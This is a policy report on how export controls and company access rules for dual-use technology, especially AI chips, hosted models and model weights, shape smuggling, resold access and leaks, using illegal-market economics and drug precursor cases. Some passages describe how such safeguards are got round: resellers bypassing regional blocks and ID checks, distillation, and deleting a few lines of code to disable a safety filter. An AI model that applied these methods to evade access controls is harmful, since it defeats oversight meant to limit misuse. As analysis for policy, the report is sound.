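# How Access Rules for Dual-Use Technology Shape Black Markets and Leaks

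## What illicit diffusion is and how access rules can affect it

Illicit diffusion is the spread of a restricted technology to people the rules exclude, through smuggling, resold access, theft or unauthorised copying. The restrictions mostly apply to dual-use technology, which has legitimate civilian uses but can also be used for weapons, attacks or other serious harm. Governments and companies try to keep this technology from some people while letting others use it. Some of it still reaches the people they exclude, and researchers disagree about how much the restrictions shape illicit diffusion and whether they reduce it overall.

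Illicit diffusion of AI can involve hardware, access to a service, or a copied file. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with diverting AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Developers in China also use resellers to buy access to Claude, a family of AI models that the US company Anthropic does not offer there, as the researcher Zilan Qian (2026) described in the newsletter ChinaTalk. An employee of an AI company could also copy a file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and post it online. Customs officers can seize a server and Anthropic can close an account, but nobody can take back the file once it has been posted.

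### Dual-use technology and access policy

Legal definitions of dual use are often narrower than the one above. EU law covers items with both civil and military purposes, including software and technology, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. *Double-edged tech*, a policy brief from CFG, points out that a US rule on pathogen research is broader, covering work that might affect public health, crops or the environment. The broader sense suits AI better, because a criminal attack on a hospital's computers does serious harm but isn't military. CFG also notes that EU law and the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among some forty states, exempt software that is generally available to the public. Publishing a program can therefore exempt it from these controls.

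An access policy is a set of rules for who may obtain a technology, in what form and on what conditions. The export licence is the oldest instrument in common use. An exporter seeking one in the EU must name the end-user, the destination and the intended use, and keep records for five years. The United States requires licences for advanced AI chips bound for China. In November 2026 it extended the requirement to chips for overseas data centres that rent out significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

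Companies can also restrict access themselves. With regional blocking, a company refuses service based on a user's location. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused service to firms that are more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions, wherever those firms operate. Know-your-customer checks verify customers' identities before or during service. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Tiered access gives vetted users capabilities that the public does not get.

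Most of these company controls depend on withholding the model's weights. A developer that keeps the weights can restrict customers to an API, which lets software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) explains that user checks and content filters usually need the API, because a person who has the model can remove them. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, deleting a few lines of code disabled the safety filter.

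### Goods, services and copies

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) splits the task of stopping AI from spreading into securing chips, securing model weights and keeping dangerous capabilities from rogue users. A similar division works for other restricted technology, because physical goods, hosted services and copyable information leak in different ways.

When a physical good leaks, a particular object leaves the lawful supply chain. The smuggler needs another object for the next customer, so production and freight limit the trade. The leaked object can in principle be recovered, if a government can find it and wants to seize it. According to CFG, computing hardware is easier to trace than data, algorithms or models.

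A hosted service leaks when an excluded person uses it, and the provider can stop that use quickly. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that both would be shut off for every customer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) attributes the blanket shutdown to the company's inability to separate foreign from domestic users at short notice. International access to Fable, the more widely used model, returned on 1 July.

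Shutting out the right people is thus much harder than simply shutting out everybody. Qian reports that resellers can replace a banned account within hours. Closing an account also does not retrieve what its user has already received. A developer who has collected enough of a model's answers can use them for distillation, which means training another model on them so that it acquires similar abilities.

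When information leaks, the owner still has the original, but the leaked copy can be reproduced without limit. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical model of release decisions, accounts for this with a separate one-time loss from publishing weights, because no one can recall them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) likewise describes use as very hard to prevent once weights reach malicious actors or the public, so it focuses on safeguards applied before then. One suggestion is a model that runs only on specific hardware, so that using a copied file would also require a physical good.

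Such ties already exist in a weaker form. Commey notes that users have effective access to a very large open-weight model, such as the Chinese system Kimi K3, only if they also have the computing power to run it. A chip can leak as a service without crossing a border if its owner rents out remote access to it. The US rule of November 2026 is meant to close that gap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

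### The channels

| Channel | How the technology reaches an excluded person | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Goods leave a lawful supply chain for an unauthorised buyer | Sometimes, by seizure |
| Resale of access | An account holder passes the use of a service to others | Future use only, and new accounts replace closed ones |
| Theft or insider leak | An intruder or a member of staff takes a file, a design or login details | Login details yes, copied files no |
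| Distillation | A developer trains a model on the outputs of a restricted one | No, once the new model exists |
| Independent reproduction | Another team builds an equivalent by its own work | Not a leak, and lawful |

The table includes independent reproduction because it also leaves an excluded person with the capability. But counts of illicit diffusion must exclude it, because a customs service that stops every smuggled chip has done its job even if a foreign firm designs a comparable one.

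Restrictions can still encourage reproduction. This is one form of displacement, in which a restriction moves demand to another supplier, product or channel instead of ending it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that buyers who cannot get the best chips will use more lower-grade ones, and that controls will strengthen China's incentive to build a supply chain free of US technology. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a precedent in satellite navigation, arguing that the mere possibility of the United States denying others its GPS signal drove Europe, Russia and China to build or revive their own systems. States also have military and industrial reasons to want their own satellites, so it is hard to tell how much of this building the threat caused.

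The legal status of the traffic also varies. Black-market trade is illegal where it takes place. Grey-market trade is legal or tolerated there but breaks a supplier's terms or another country's law. The resale of Claude in China is mostly grey. Qian notes that the resellers lack the registration that Chinese rules require, but that most go unpunished.

Commey's model offers a simple way to combine the channels. Suppose each channel delivers the technology to a given group at a constant average rate, independently of the others. The group's overall rate is then the sum of the separate rates, and its average wait is one divided by that sum. Commey assumes an overall rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, which implies a wait of about 1.05 years. If theft contributed 0.25 a year to that rate, perfect security against theft would lengthen the wait only to about 1.43 years, because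 the other channels would stay open. Displacement would shorten the wait again, since would-be thieves would turn to those channels.

### What to compare

The effect of an access rule is the difference between how the technology spread and how it would have spread without the rule, with everything else the same. A count of smuggled goods does not measure this difference. Sales that were lawful before the rule become illegal after it, so some growth in illegal trade follows almost by definition. Suppose a country imports 100 machines a year before a ban. If smugglers bring in 20 a year afterward, illegal trade has risen from zero to 20, but total access has fallen by 80. If smugglers bring in 60 and a rival supplier sells another 50, total access has risen to 110, and the ban has failed on that measure, whatever else it achieved.

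Qian argues that blocking rarely stops determined users and instead raises the cost of access, which creates a profitable market for anyone who can lower it. There is good evidence that such a market forms, since each new check at Anthropic led to a service for getting past it. But users who gave up when they met a check don't appear in the resale market, and without an estimate of their number, the net effect of blocking is unknown. Some customers may also use resellers as much for the discount as to get around the block.

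An assessment of a rule needs four quantities, each compared with and without it.

**Total access** is the amount of the technology that the targeted country or group can use through lawful and unlawful routes combined. AI chips are often measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Access to a hosted model can be measured in users or requests. For a published file, the number of people able to run it is a better measure than the number of copies.

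**Access by dangerous users** can move quite differently from the total. Anderljung and Hazell call the underlying problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, since nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses hinders good ones. They assess a rule by multiplying two ratios:

- *Value Ratio* = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- *Targetedness Ratio* = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a misuse ÷ average effect on a use)

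A product above one means that the harm the rule prevents is greater than the benefit it removes. If a rule removes 40 per cent of legitimate use and 10 per cent of misuse, total access falls steeply, but the rule is a net gain only if the harm from misuse was originally more than four times the benefit of legitimate use.

**Delay** is how much longer a group must wait for the technology, and its effect depends heavily on which group is waiting. In Commey's model, a group with acquisition rate λ has obtained a substitute by time *t* with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Immediate release would therefore add q·e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability at that time, where *q* is the technology's usefulness to the group. With Commey's assumed rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, release would add, after one year, about 39 per cent of the full benefit for the adversaries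 and about 50 per cent for the defenders. Opportunists with almost no other way to get the technology would gain nearly the full benefit. Withholding therefore hinders opportunists most, and on these numbers it hinders defenders more than sophisticated adversaries.

Commey does not conclude that developers should release, because the harm from opportunists may outweigh everything else. Commey also assumed the rates rather than measuring them. The model treats each group's acquisition as independent, so it excludes the case where someone posts a stolen file publicly and every group gets it on the same day.

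**Visibility** is how much the authorities can see of who uses the technology and for what. A licensing system improves visibility of those who apply, because they must declare the end-user, but may reduce visibility of those who evade it. For example, when a request reaches Anthropic through a reseller, the company sees the reseller's address and not the user's. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) mainly objects to closing access to open-weight models without other forms of governance because demand moves to places that regulators can see and govern less well. This is a real drawback, although a small hidden trade may still be less dangerous than a large visible one.

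The same four quantities can be used to compare a rule announced before a technology's release with one imposed afterwards. The June 2026 order was imposed after release, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that it came without published criteria.

### Why the traffic is hard to measure

People who trade illegally hide the evidence and sometimes fake evidence of compliance. In the server case, the Department of Justice alleges that the defendants set up thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse for inspectors to count when the real machines were already in China. Even the size of this one alleged scheme is uncertain. The intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers over 2024 and 2025, but the only diversion figure tied to specific dates is at least $510 million, over a few weeks in spring 2025.

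The number of prosecutions also depends on how much effort prosecutors make. In October 2026 the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced another large case, but more such cases could mean more smuggling or merely better detection. Reports of leaks are similarly skewed towards people who are careless or talk about what they did. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that members of a private chat group had gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model, but a spy service with the same access would be unlikely to reveal it. Sales figures can instead overstate illicit access, because some resellers secretly substitute a weaker model for the one the customer paid for.

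Even a perfect count would not show whether access rules cause smuggling, because governments tend to place the tightest rules where they already expect evasion. The November 2026 rule requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. If these five countries later have both strict licensing and heavy smuggling, that would not mean the licensing caused the smuggling.

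Researchers therefore study the question in several ways. Economic theory predicts how buyers and sellers respond to a restriction, but not how strongly. Price and trade records from earlier restrictions can reveal shortages or suspicious rerouting of goods, and case histories of machine tools, nuclear equipment, encryption and hacking tools show how particular controls failed or held. For AI, researchers have statistical estimates of smuggled chips, audits of resold access and reports of leaked models. Evidence on timing comes from regimes whose members agreed on access rules early. This evidence is hard to interpret because members may have managed early agreement only for technologies that were easier to control.

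## What economic theory predicts when a good is restricted

A smuggler's price must cover the goods, the cost of hiding them and the risk of losing them. The textbook model of illegal trade adds up these costs to predict the price under a ban, then uses buyers' sensitivity to price to predict how much they will still buy. Becker, Murphy and Grossman developed the model in *The Market for Illegal Goods* (2006) with drugs as their main example, but they intended it for any good whose production a government bans.

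### How a ban raises the price

The model assumes many competing suppliers with the same constant cost per unit. The government catches some of them, confiscates their goods and punishes them. Competition drives the price down to the average cost of a unit that actually reaches a buyer:

*P* = (*c* + *A*)(1 + *θ*) + *θF*

- *c* is the cost of supplying a unit legally.
- *A* is the extra cost per unit of operating illegally. It includes using routes that are harder to watch and doing without courts to enforce contracts.
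- *F* is the penalty per unit caught, with prison terms converted into money.
- *θ* is the odds of capture, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability. If the authorities catch one shipment in five, *p* is 0.2 and *θ* is 0.25.

The formula uses odds because revenue from delivered goods has to cover the losses on seized ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a server costs $30,000, evasion costs $5,000, the penalty is $10,000 and the authorities catch one server in five. To deliver 80 servers, smugglers must send 100. They spend $3.5 million on buying and hiding them, plus $200,000 in penalties on the 20 seized. Dividing the $3.7 million total by 80 gives a price of $46,250, about 1.54 times the legal price. Of the extra $16,250, evasion accounts for $5,000, replacing seized servers for $8,750 and penalties for $2,500.

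Suppliers keep spending on evasion until another dollar saves only a dollar in expected losses. A heavier penalty therefore leads them to spend more on evasion, which offsets some of the penalty's effect. Evasion costs can also be far larger than in this example. After Beijing rationed car licence plates, traders illegally sold at least 11 per cent of the quota, and *The Black Market for Beijing License Plates* estimates that transaction costs consumed between 61 and 82 per cent of the gains from those trades.

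A government can thus raise the illicit price by making evasion more expensive, even if it catches no one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) defends its proposed checks on these grounds. A determined smuggler could evade any one of them, but each adds some cost, and the costs compound when exporters use several together.

### How buyers respond

The effect of the higher price depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in quantity bought for each one per cent change in price. Economists call demand inelastic when the elasticity is between 0 and −1, so that purchases fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises. Demand is elastic when purchases fall by a larger percentage. If buyers purchased 100 servers before the ban, for $3 million, the price rise in the example would have these effects:

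| Elasticity | Servers bought under the ban | Change in quantity | Total spending | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 81 | −19% | $3.72 million | +24% |
| −1.0 | 65 | −35% | $3.00 million | None |
| −1.5 | 52 | −48% | $2.42 million | −19% |

Total access falls in every row. Spending rises only when demand is inelastic, because the higher price on the remaining sales outweighs the lost sales. Competing suppliers on average only cover their costs, so buyers' total spending equals what suppliers spend on buying, hiding and replacing goods and on penalties. With an elasticity of −0.5, the ban reduces the number of servers by a fifth but increases the resources used to supply them by a quarter.

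Smugglers can make large profits even when a ban is reducing access. In the example, a smuggler whose server gets through makes $11,250, and one whose server is seized loses $45,000. If four smugglers succeed for every one who fails, the average profit is zero. But those who succeed still make large profits, and Becker and colleagues argue that such profits help drug traffickers corrupt officials.

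Estimates of the elasticity of demand for illegal drugs vary widely around −0.5. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives preliminary estimates of short-run elasticities for language models that are just above one in size. At −1.1, the price rise in the example would reduce purchases by 38 per cent but spending by only 4 per cent. Because this elasticity is so close to the dividing line of −1, theory gives little guidance on whether a restriction would expand or shrink illicit spending. The estimates also come from lawful sales of model access, and a developer who needs smuggled chips to train a model might respond quite differently to a price rise.

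Demand is more elastic when buyers have a good substitute. In *Violence in Illicit Markets*, Prieger and Kulick (2015) examined a possible ban on menthol cigarettes and suggested that legal menthol e-cigarettes would make demand for the banned product more elastic, limiting the rise in illegal revenue. A lawful chip from another supplier would similarly shrink the market for smuggled ones. But the buyer would still have a chip, so a small black market may only mean that buyers have switched suppliers.

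Prieger and Kulick also allow for buyers who refuse to break the law at any price, whom Becker and colleagues leave out. They cite a survey in which only a quarter of menthol smokers said they would find a way to buy a menthol brand after a ban, though Prieger and Kulick suspect that some respondents hid their intentions. Law-abiding buyers can reverse the prediction about spending. In the example with an elasticity of −0.5, spending would fall if these buyers had made more than about 19 per cent of purchases before the ban. They probably matter for AI hardware, since large international companies have much to lose from breaking export law.

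### Whether a ban is worth its cost

Becker and colleagues also find that, even if enforcement costs the government nothing, a ban can improve welfare only if the social value of the last unit sold is below its marginal revenue. Social value is what the unit is worth to the buyer minus the harm it does to everyone else. Marginal revenue is the amount by which selling the unit changes buyers' total spending.

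When demand is inelastic, marginal revenue is negative because removing a unit raises total spending, and with it the resources that suppliers use up. A ban is then worthwhile only if the unit's social value is negative enough to outweigh those extra resources. At an elasticity of −0.5, the harm from the last $30,000 server would have to exceed $60,000 for even mild enforcement to be worthwhile. At −1.5, the threshold would be $20,000.

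They then show that a tax can achieve the same reduction more cheaply. Suppose the government in the example legalised the servers with a tax of $16,000 each, while still pursuing anyone who sold untaxed ones. The legal price would be $46,000, slightly below the smugglers' $46,250, so buyers would have no reason to go to a smuggler. They would buy about as few servers as under the ban. With an elasticity of −0.5, the government would collect about $1.3 million that smugglers would otherwise spend on evasion, replacements and penalties.

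This argument depends on the government being able to punish untaxed sales severely enough to keep the smugglers' price above the taxed one. Governments often fail to do this. In *Illegal markets for cigarettes and e-cigarettes*, Kenkel and Phillips attribute illegal cigarette markets to high excise taxes and report an estimate that illegal cigarettes make up about 10 per cent of world consumption.

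The case for a ban is much stronger for technology that could cause mass harm. If one server in 10,000 contributed to an attack that did $1 billion of damage, the average harm would be $100,000 per server, well above the $60,000 threshold. If one in 100,000 did, the average would be $10,000, too low to justify a ban. The result depends on a small probability that nobody can measure well. A government that could identify the dangerous buyer would do much better to refuse that one sale than to tax or ban all sales.

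Export controls also differ from drug laws in whose costs count. Becker and colleagues treat the extra resources spent on illegal supply as a loss to society. A government trying to slow a rival's military may not mind if the rival pays more, and may even consider it a benefit. The government can also put seized servers to lawful use, whereas Becker and colleagues treat confiscated goods as wasted. Both differences make restricting exports look better than restricting drugs.

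### When the most dangerous buyers will pay the most

The model assumes that every unit is equally harmful, so in the model it doesn't matter who stops buying. This is a poor assumption for dual-use technology. Suppose 100 buyers each want one server, and 10 of them are dangerous and would each pay up to $100,000. If the price rises to $46,250 and 30 of the ordinary buyers give up, total purchases fall by 30 per cent, but all 10 dangerous buyers still buy. Their share of purchases rises from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent.

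Pricing out these buyers would require much stronger enforcement. Even if smugglers spent no more on evasion, the authorities would have to catch 59 per cent of shipments or raise the penalty from $10,000 to $225,000. But many dangerous people are poor, and a higher price could stop a lone criminal with a few thousand dollars while barely affecting a well-funded state programme.

A uniform tax is particularly bad at controlling a good when some buyers are much more dangerous than others. *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* (Diamond, 1973) studies congested facilities whose users harm one another to different degrees but all pay the same price. When demand depends only on price, the best surcharge is an average of the harms, weighted by how strongly each user's demand responds to the price. Someone who would pay almost anything has almost no influence on the surcharge,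 however dangerous they are, because it wouldn't deter them. Checking who the buyers are can keep such a person out even when a uniform price would not.

Another option is to pay the owner not to sell. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) models a seller with one object. Selling it would harm the people who don't get it, and the amount of harm depends on who does. If these harms are much larger than the object's value to any buyer, the seller earns the most by keeping the object and collecting payments from the potential victims.

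Jehiel and colleagues' main example is Ukraine, which had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil after the Soviet Union broke up. It agreed to give up nuclear weapons, and in 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling them. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can make a binding commitment, but a smuggler who is paid not to sell can still sell the next day.

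Even a rich buyer may fail to find a seller of a restricted good. Cook, Ludwig and colleagues (2005), in *Underground Gun Markets*, found that Chicago's illegal gun market had few buyers, few sellers and little reliable information. Gangs could overcome some of these problems, but their leaders mostly supplied guns only to members, usually as loans or rentals with conditions. In such a market, the price understates how hard the good is to get, because it doesn't reflect buyers who would have paid but never found a seller. A restriction can therefore reduce access by keeping the market small and its participants distrustful, even if the goods sold are cheap.

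### Few sellers and growing markets

The prediction that illegal revenue rises when demand is inelastic also depends on how sellers compete. Prieger and Kulick, in research funded under a contract to the tobacco company Altria, compared three market structures with enforcement aimed only at suppliers. With many competing sellers and inelastic demand, tougher enforcement raised revenue. Revenue did not change when sellers offered slightly different products and buyers spent a fixed share of their income on them. Revenue fell when a few sellers competed by limiting supply. These sellers would already have raised the price until demand became elastic, so when enforcement increased their costs and pushed the price higher, they lost more revenue from reduced sales than they gained from the higher price.

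Prieger and Kulick consider the competitive version most realistic for cigarettes. Caulkins, in *A budding science of illegal markets*, likewise writes that relatively small organisations dominate illegal markets. But AI servers may be an exception, since the US prosecution described earlier concerned billions of dollars of purchases by a single intermediary. If a few such buyers dominate the trade, a fall in smuggling revenue after a crackdown would be weak evidence of how sensitive the final customers are to price.

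Tougher enforcement often fails to raise prices, which is a more serious problem for the model. In *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, Caulkins and Reuter (2010) think it plausible that a US cocaine seller's risk of prison rose more than fivefold between 1985 and 2005, yet the price fell by three quarters. Drawing on a small and flawed set of studies, *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* (2014) concludes that prohibition itself raises prices far above legal levels, but finds little evidence that prices rise further when arrests, imprisonment or seizures become more likely.

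Part of the explanation may be that production became cheaper. Prieger and Kulick cite a UN finding that coca yields per hectare rose by 40 per cent in the early 2000s. A fall in *c* can hide an increase in the other terms, especially in computing, where costs fall quickly. The price of a smuggled chip should therefore be compared with the lawful price on the same day. The effect of tougher enforcement may also be too small to notice. In the server example, raising the odds of capture by 10 per cent raises the price by only 2.4 per cent and, at an elasticity of −0.5, cuts purchases by 1.2 per cent.

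Enforcement also weakens as the market grows. If customs officers can seize 20 servers a year, they stop one in five when smugglers send 100, but only one in 50 when smugglers send 1,000. In the example, the price would fall from $46,250 to about $35,900 even if the officers worked just as hard. Caulkins and Reuter conjecture that many drug markets can settle either at a small size with high prices or at a large size with low ones, and that enforcement is better at preventing a mass market from forming than at shrinking one. If they are right, that would favour restricting a technology before illicit suppliers become established. But they acknowledge that the idea is hard to test because researchers rarely have good data on emerging markets.

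Drug markets may be a poor guide to other restricted goods. In *Illegal markets* (2026), the introduction to a collection of studies on nine illegal trades, Peter Reuter, Jonathan Caulkins and Beau Kilmer criticise Becker for presuming that drug markets work like legal ones. They argue that no single illegal market can represent the rest. Drug markets are also unusually violent and attract unusually intensive enforcement, according to the University of Maryland's *Illegal Markets Have Less in Common Than We Might Think*. Becker and colleagues' formula is still useful for separating the costs of a restriction, but their conclusions about the war on drugs don't transfer directly to chips, let alone to software.

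### Information that buyers can copy

Software does not fit a more basic assumption, that a supplier must obtain another unit for each sale. Once a file has leaked, *c* is close to zero and seizures lose most of their effect.

*Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2020) shows that the price of information falls when buyers can resell it. Suppose a piece of information is worth 1 to each of two buyers, and bargaining splits the gains equally. Without resale, each buyer would pay one half. With resale, the first buyer becomes a second seller. Neither seller wants to lose the remaining sale to the other, and the remaining buyer loses little by waiting, so the price drops. It is about 0.08 when traders meet at ten times the rate at which they discount the future, and about 0.01 when they meet at a hundred times that rate.

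The first buyer can foresee this and would rather buy second. The original seller can prevent this waiting by refusing to deal with anyone else until one chosen buyer has paid, but this works only once. In the limit of very frequent trading, the seller can therefore earn no more than the information is worth to a single buyer, however many people want it.

Ali and colleagues found one way around this limit. The seller first sells tokens with no value of their own to all but one of the buyers, then sells the information at a high price to the buyer without a token. The token holders can then get the information for almost nothing, so buyers pay for tokens to avoid being the one charged the high price. The arrangement resembles a leak that the buyers jointly funded in advance, and it earns the seller as much as if resale were impossible.

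Without such a scheme, thieves have little reason to steal model weights for sale to many customers. Thieves with other motives remain a risk, because a state that wants an advantage over its rivals would keep the weights to itself, and an activist may post them for free. The economic model also assumes that buyers know the information is genuine, which is hard to establish in a market full of fakes.

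Falling illicit revenue can mean that fewer people are getting a restricted physical good, at least when demand is elastic. But revenue from copyable information can fall because the restriction has failed, since the illegal trade in a file may disappear once anyone can download it for free.

### How many holders can keep a secret

A single leak can make a file free for everyone, so the chance of a first leak matters more than the average number of leaks. If each of *n* authorised holders has an independent chance *p* of leaking a copy in a given year (*p* no longer refers to a smuggler's capture), the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent, a figure invented for illustration, that chance is about 11 per cent for 12 holders and 40 per cent for 50. Over five years, the chances rise to about 45 and 92 per cent. Only people or organisations with a copy are holders,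 so customers who use a model through an API don't count.

Real holders differ in how likely they are to leak, and their risks are not independent. One holder with a 20 per cent chance of leaking is a greater danger than 49 holders with a 0.1 per cent chance each, whose combined risk is under 5 per cent. Security standards for admission can therefore matter more than the number of holders admitted.

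Holders may also use the same vulnerable software, so that one flaw exposes all of them. Suppose that half of each holder's 1 per cent risk came from a shared flaw. The chance of at least one leak among 50 holders would then be about 23 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for independent holders. It would be lower because failures would tend to happen together, and for a public leak it makes little difference whether one holder fails or all 50 do. This doesn't make shared software safer, since a serious flaw could raise every holder's risk well above 1 per cent.

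Restricting access reduces the number of holders, but it leaves more people without access, who then have a reason to bribe or hack the remaining holders. In the example, cutting the number of holders from 50 to 12 would backfire only if it raised each remaining holder's yearly risk from 1 per cent to more than about 4.1 per cent. Theory doesn't predict whether exclusion raises the risk that much.

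### Predictions that data can test

- **Smuggled goods should cost more than lawful ones**, as some reports of AI chips in China suggest. A lower price would mean that the seller had a cheaper source, or was selling something else. Discounts on resold Claude access need an explanation of this kind.
- **The premium should rise when evasion becomes more expensive or capture more likely.** If it doesn't, the new rule may not have made smuggling harder, or buyers may have found a substitute.
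- **Smugglers should favour the most powerful version of a good** if evasion costs and penalties are the same for every item, because these costs are then a smaller share of its value.
- **Total access should fall even where illicit spending rises.** If lawful and smuggled purchases together don't fall, the model is missing something, such as a new supplier or growing demand.
- **The same enforcement effort should have more effect in a small market than in a large one.** This requires data from before the trade became established.
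- **The price of copied information should collapse once several independent people can sell it.** If it stays high, sellers may be colluding, buyers may be unable to identify genuine copies, or the scarce item may be something else, such as computing power.
- **First leaks should become more likely as more people hold copies**, if the holders are equally careful. Comparing technologies by their number of holders won't test this fairly if owners share widely only what they consider safe.

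## Price and trade data from earlier restrictions

Records from before and after earlier restrictions can help check some of these predictions. Precursors, the chemicals from which illegal laboratories make drugs, are a good first case because many have ordinary medical or industrial uses. Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, from which laboratories make methamphetamine, are cheap and easy to get because the pharmaceutical industry uses them so widely, according to *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, a study of Czech controls. Banning them would take away common cold medicines, so governments mostly try to control who buys them and how much.

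### Methamphetamine precursors

In mid-1995 the US government acted against suppliers of methamphetamine precursors. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) compares the methamphetamine market before and after this action. The price tripled and purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, admissions for drug treatment by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

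The price returned to its original level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions and arrests took longer, approaching their earlier levels within 18 months. Judging by price alone would therefore understate how long the disruption lasted. If admissions rose steadily back to their earlier level over the 18 months, the action prevented about as many as would normally occur in four and a half months.

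The study's main weakness is that the action affected the whole country at once, leaving no untouched region for comparison. Still, coincidence is unlikely because so many separate measures moved abruptly and at the same time. The price evidence is the weakest, since another US price series shows no increase in 1995. Traffickers adjusted by switching to substitute chemicals and diverting shipments from other distributors, in the United States and abroad.

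Later controls applied to cold medicines in shops. Because states adopted them at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, could compare states that already had a law with those that did not. They estimate that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 per cent. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied a stricter law that required a prescription, and used a combination of other places to estimate what would have happened without it. They found no evidence that the law affected methamphetamine prices, and concluded that such laws can close small local laboratories but are unlikely to change drug use much, because production may move out of state.

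National figures fit that conclusion. US methamphetamine production fell by 56 per cent between 2010 and 2015, but Mexico became the main supplier, according to Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) figures in *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*. Between 2007 and 2015 the price of a pure gram fell from $152 to $66, and purity rose from 56 to 92 per cent. An official who judged the controls by laboratory closures would have thought they were working, even as the drug became cheaper and stronger. The figures show that the controls failed to keep the drug scarce, but not that they made matters worse, since Mexican producers might have expanded anyway.

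### The fentanyl supply shock

China's restrictions on the synthetic opioid fentanyl moved production of the finished drug to Mexico. After China restricted fentanyl-related substances during the first Trump administration, Mexican criminal groups began making fentanyl from precursors bought from Chinese companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026).

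US overdose deaths reached an annual rate of 112,418 in August 2023, then fell by 40.5 per cent to an estimated 66,937 in the 12 months to April 2026 (Dasgupta 2026, *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*). In January 2026, Kasey Vangelov and five colleagues argued in *Science* that a supply shock, a sudden event that makes a good much scarcer, was a major cause of the fall. They proposed that Chinese action against suppliers of precursor chemicals might have produced the shock.

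Petrova (2026) reports in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* that the average purity of seized fentanyl powder fell from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to about 11 per cent at the end of 2024. Dealers often dilute a scarce drug instead of raising its price, but buyers still pay more for the drug itself. If the price per gram of powder had stayed the same, the fentanyl in it would have cost about 2.3 times as much. Fentanyl seizures also fell by 37 per cent between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024.

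Drug users described a shortage at the same time. On the Reddit forum r/fentanyl, the word "drought" appeared in 18 of 13,682 threads (about 0.1 per cent) between January 2020 and June 2023, and in 143 of 3,993 threads (about 3.6 per cent) over the next 16 months, according to *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*.

The comparison with Canada is the most useful part of the argument because Canadian traffickers mostly make their own fentanyl from imported precursors, while US traffickers bring in the finished drug from Mexico. A crackdown on Mexican cartels or at the US border should have had little effect in Canada, so the fall in Canadian opioid deaths that began in the third quarter of 2023 suggests a cause further up the supply chain, where the fentanyl supply in both countries depends on Chinese chemicals.

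Each measure has flaws. Wholesale seizures are purer than street samples, so a change in the mix could alter the average purity. Reddit users are not typical drug users. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* correctly notes that lower purity doesn't mean dealers sold fewer bags or pills, but if they sell the same number and each contains less fentanyl, people still get less of the drug.

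The researchers are more confident about the shortage than about China's part in it. *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* (Midgette and Reuter, 2026) says that the *Science* analysis "strongly suggested" a supply shock but proposed the Chinese link "less certainly". Peter Reuter, who co-wrote both papers, told the Associated Press that "we thought we could make a case" (Stobbe, 2026, *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years*). The University of Maryland's *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop* made a stronger claim, calling precursor restrictions the most likely reason for the shortage.

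The main problem with the Chinese explanation is timing. Deaths began falling in mid-2023, but the United States and China announced their joint crackdown only in November. Keith Humphreys, who also co-wrote the *Science* paper, suggests that China may have started months earlier. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution doubts this, because relations were tense at the time and Beijing would have wanted to publicise any enforcement. Liu (2026) likewise told a congressional committee that nobody has conclusively established that China reduced US fentanyl deaths.

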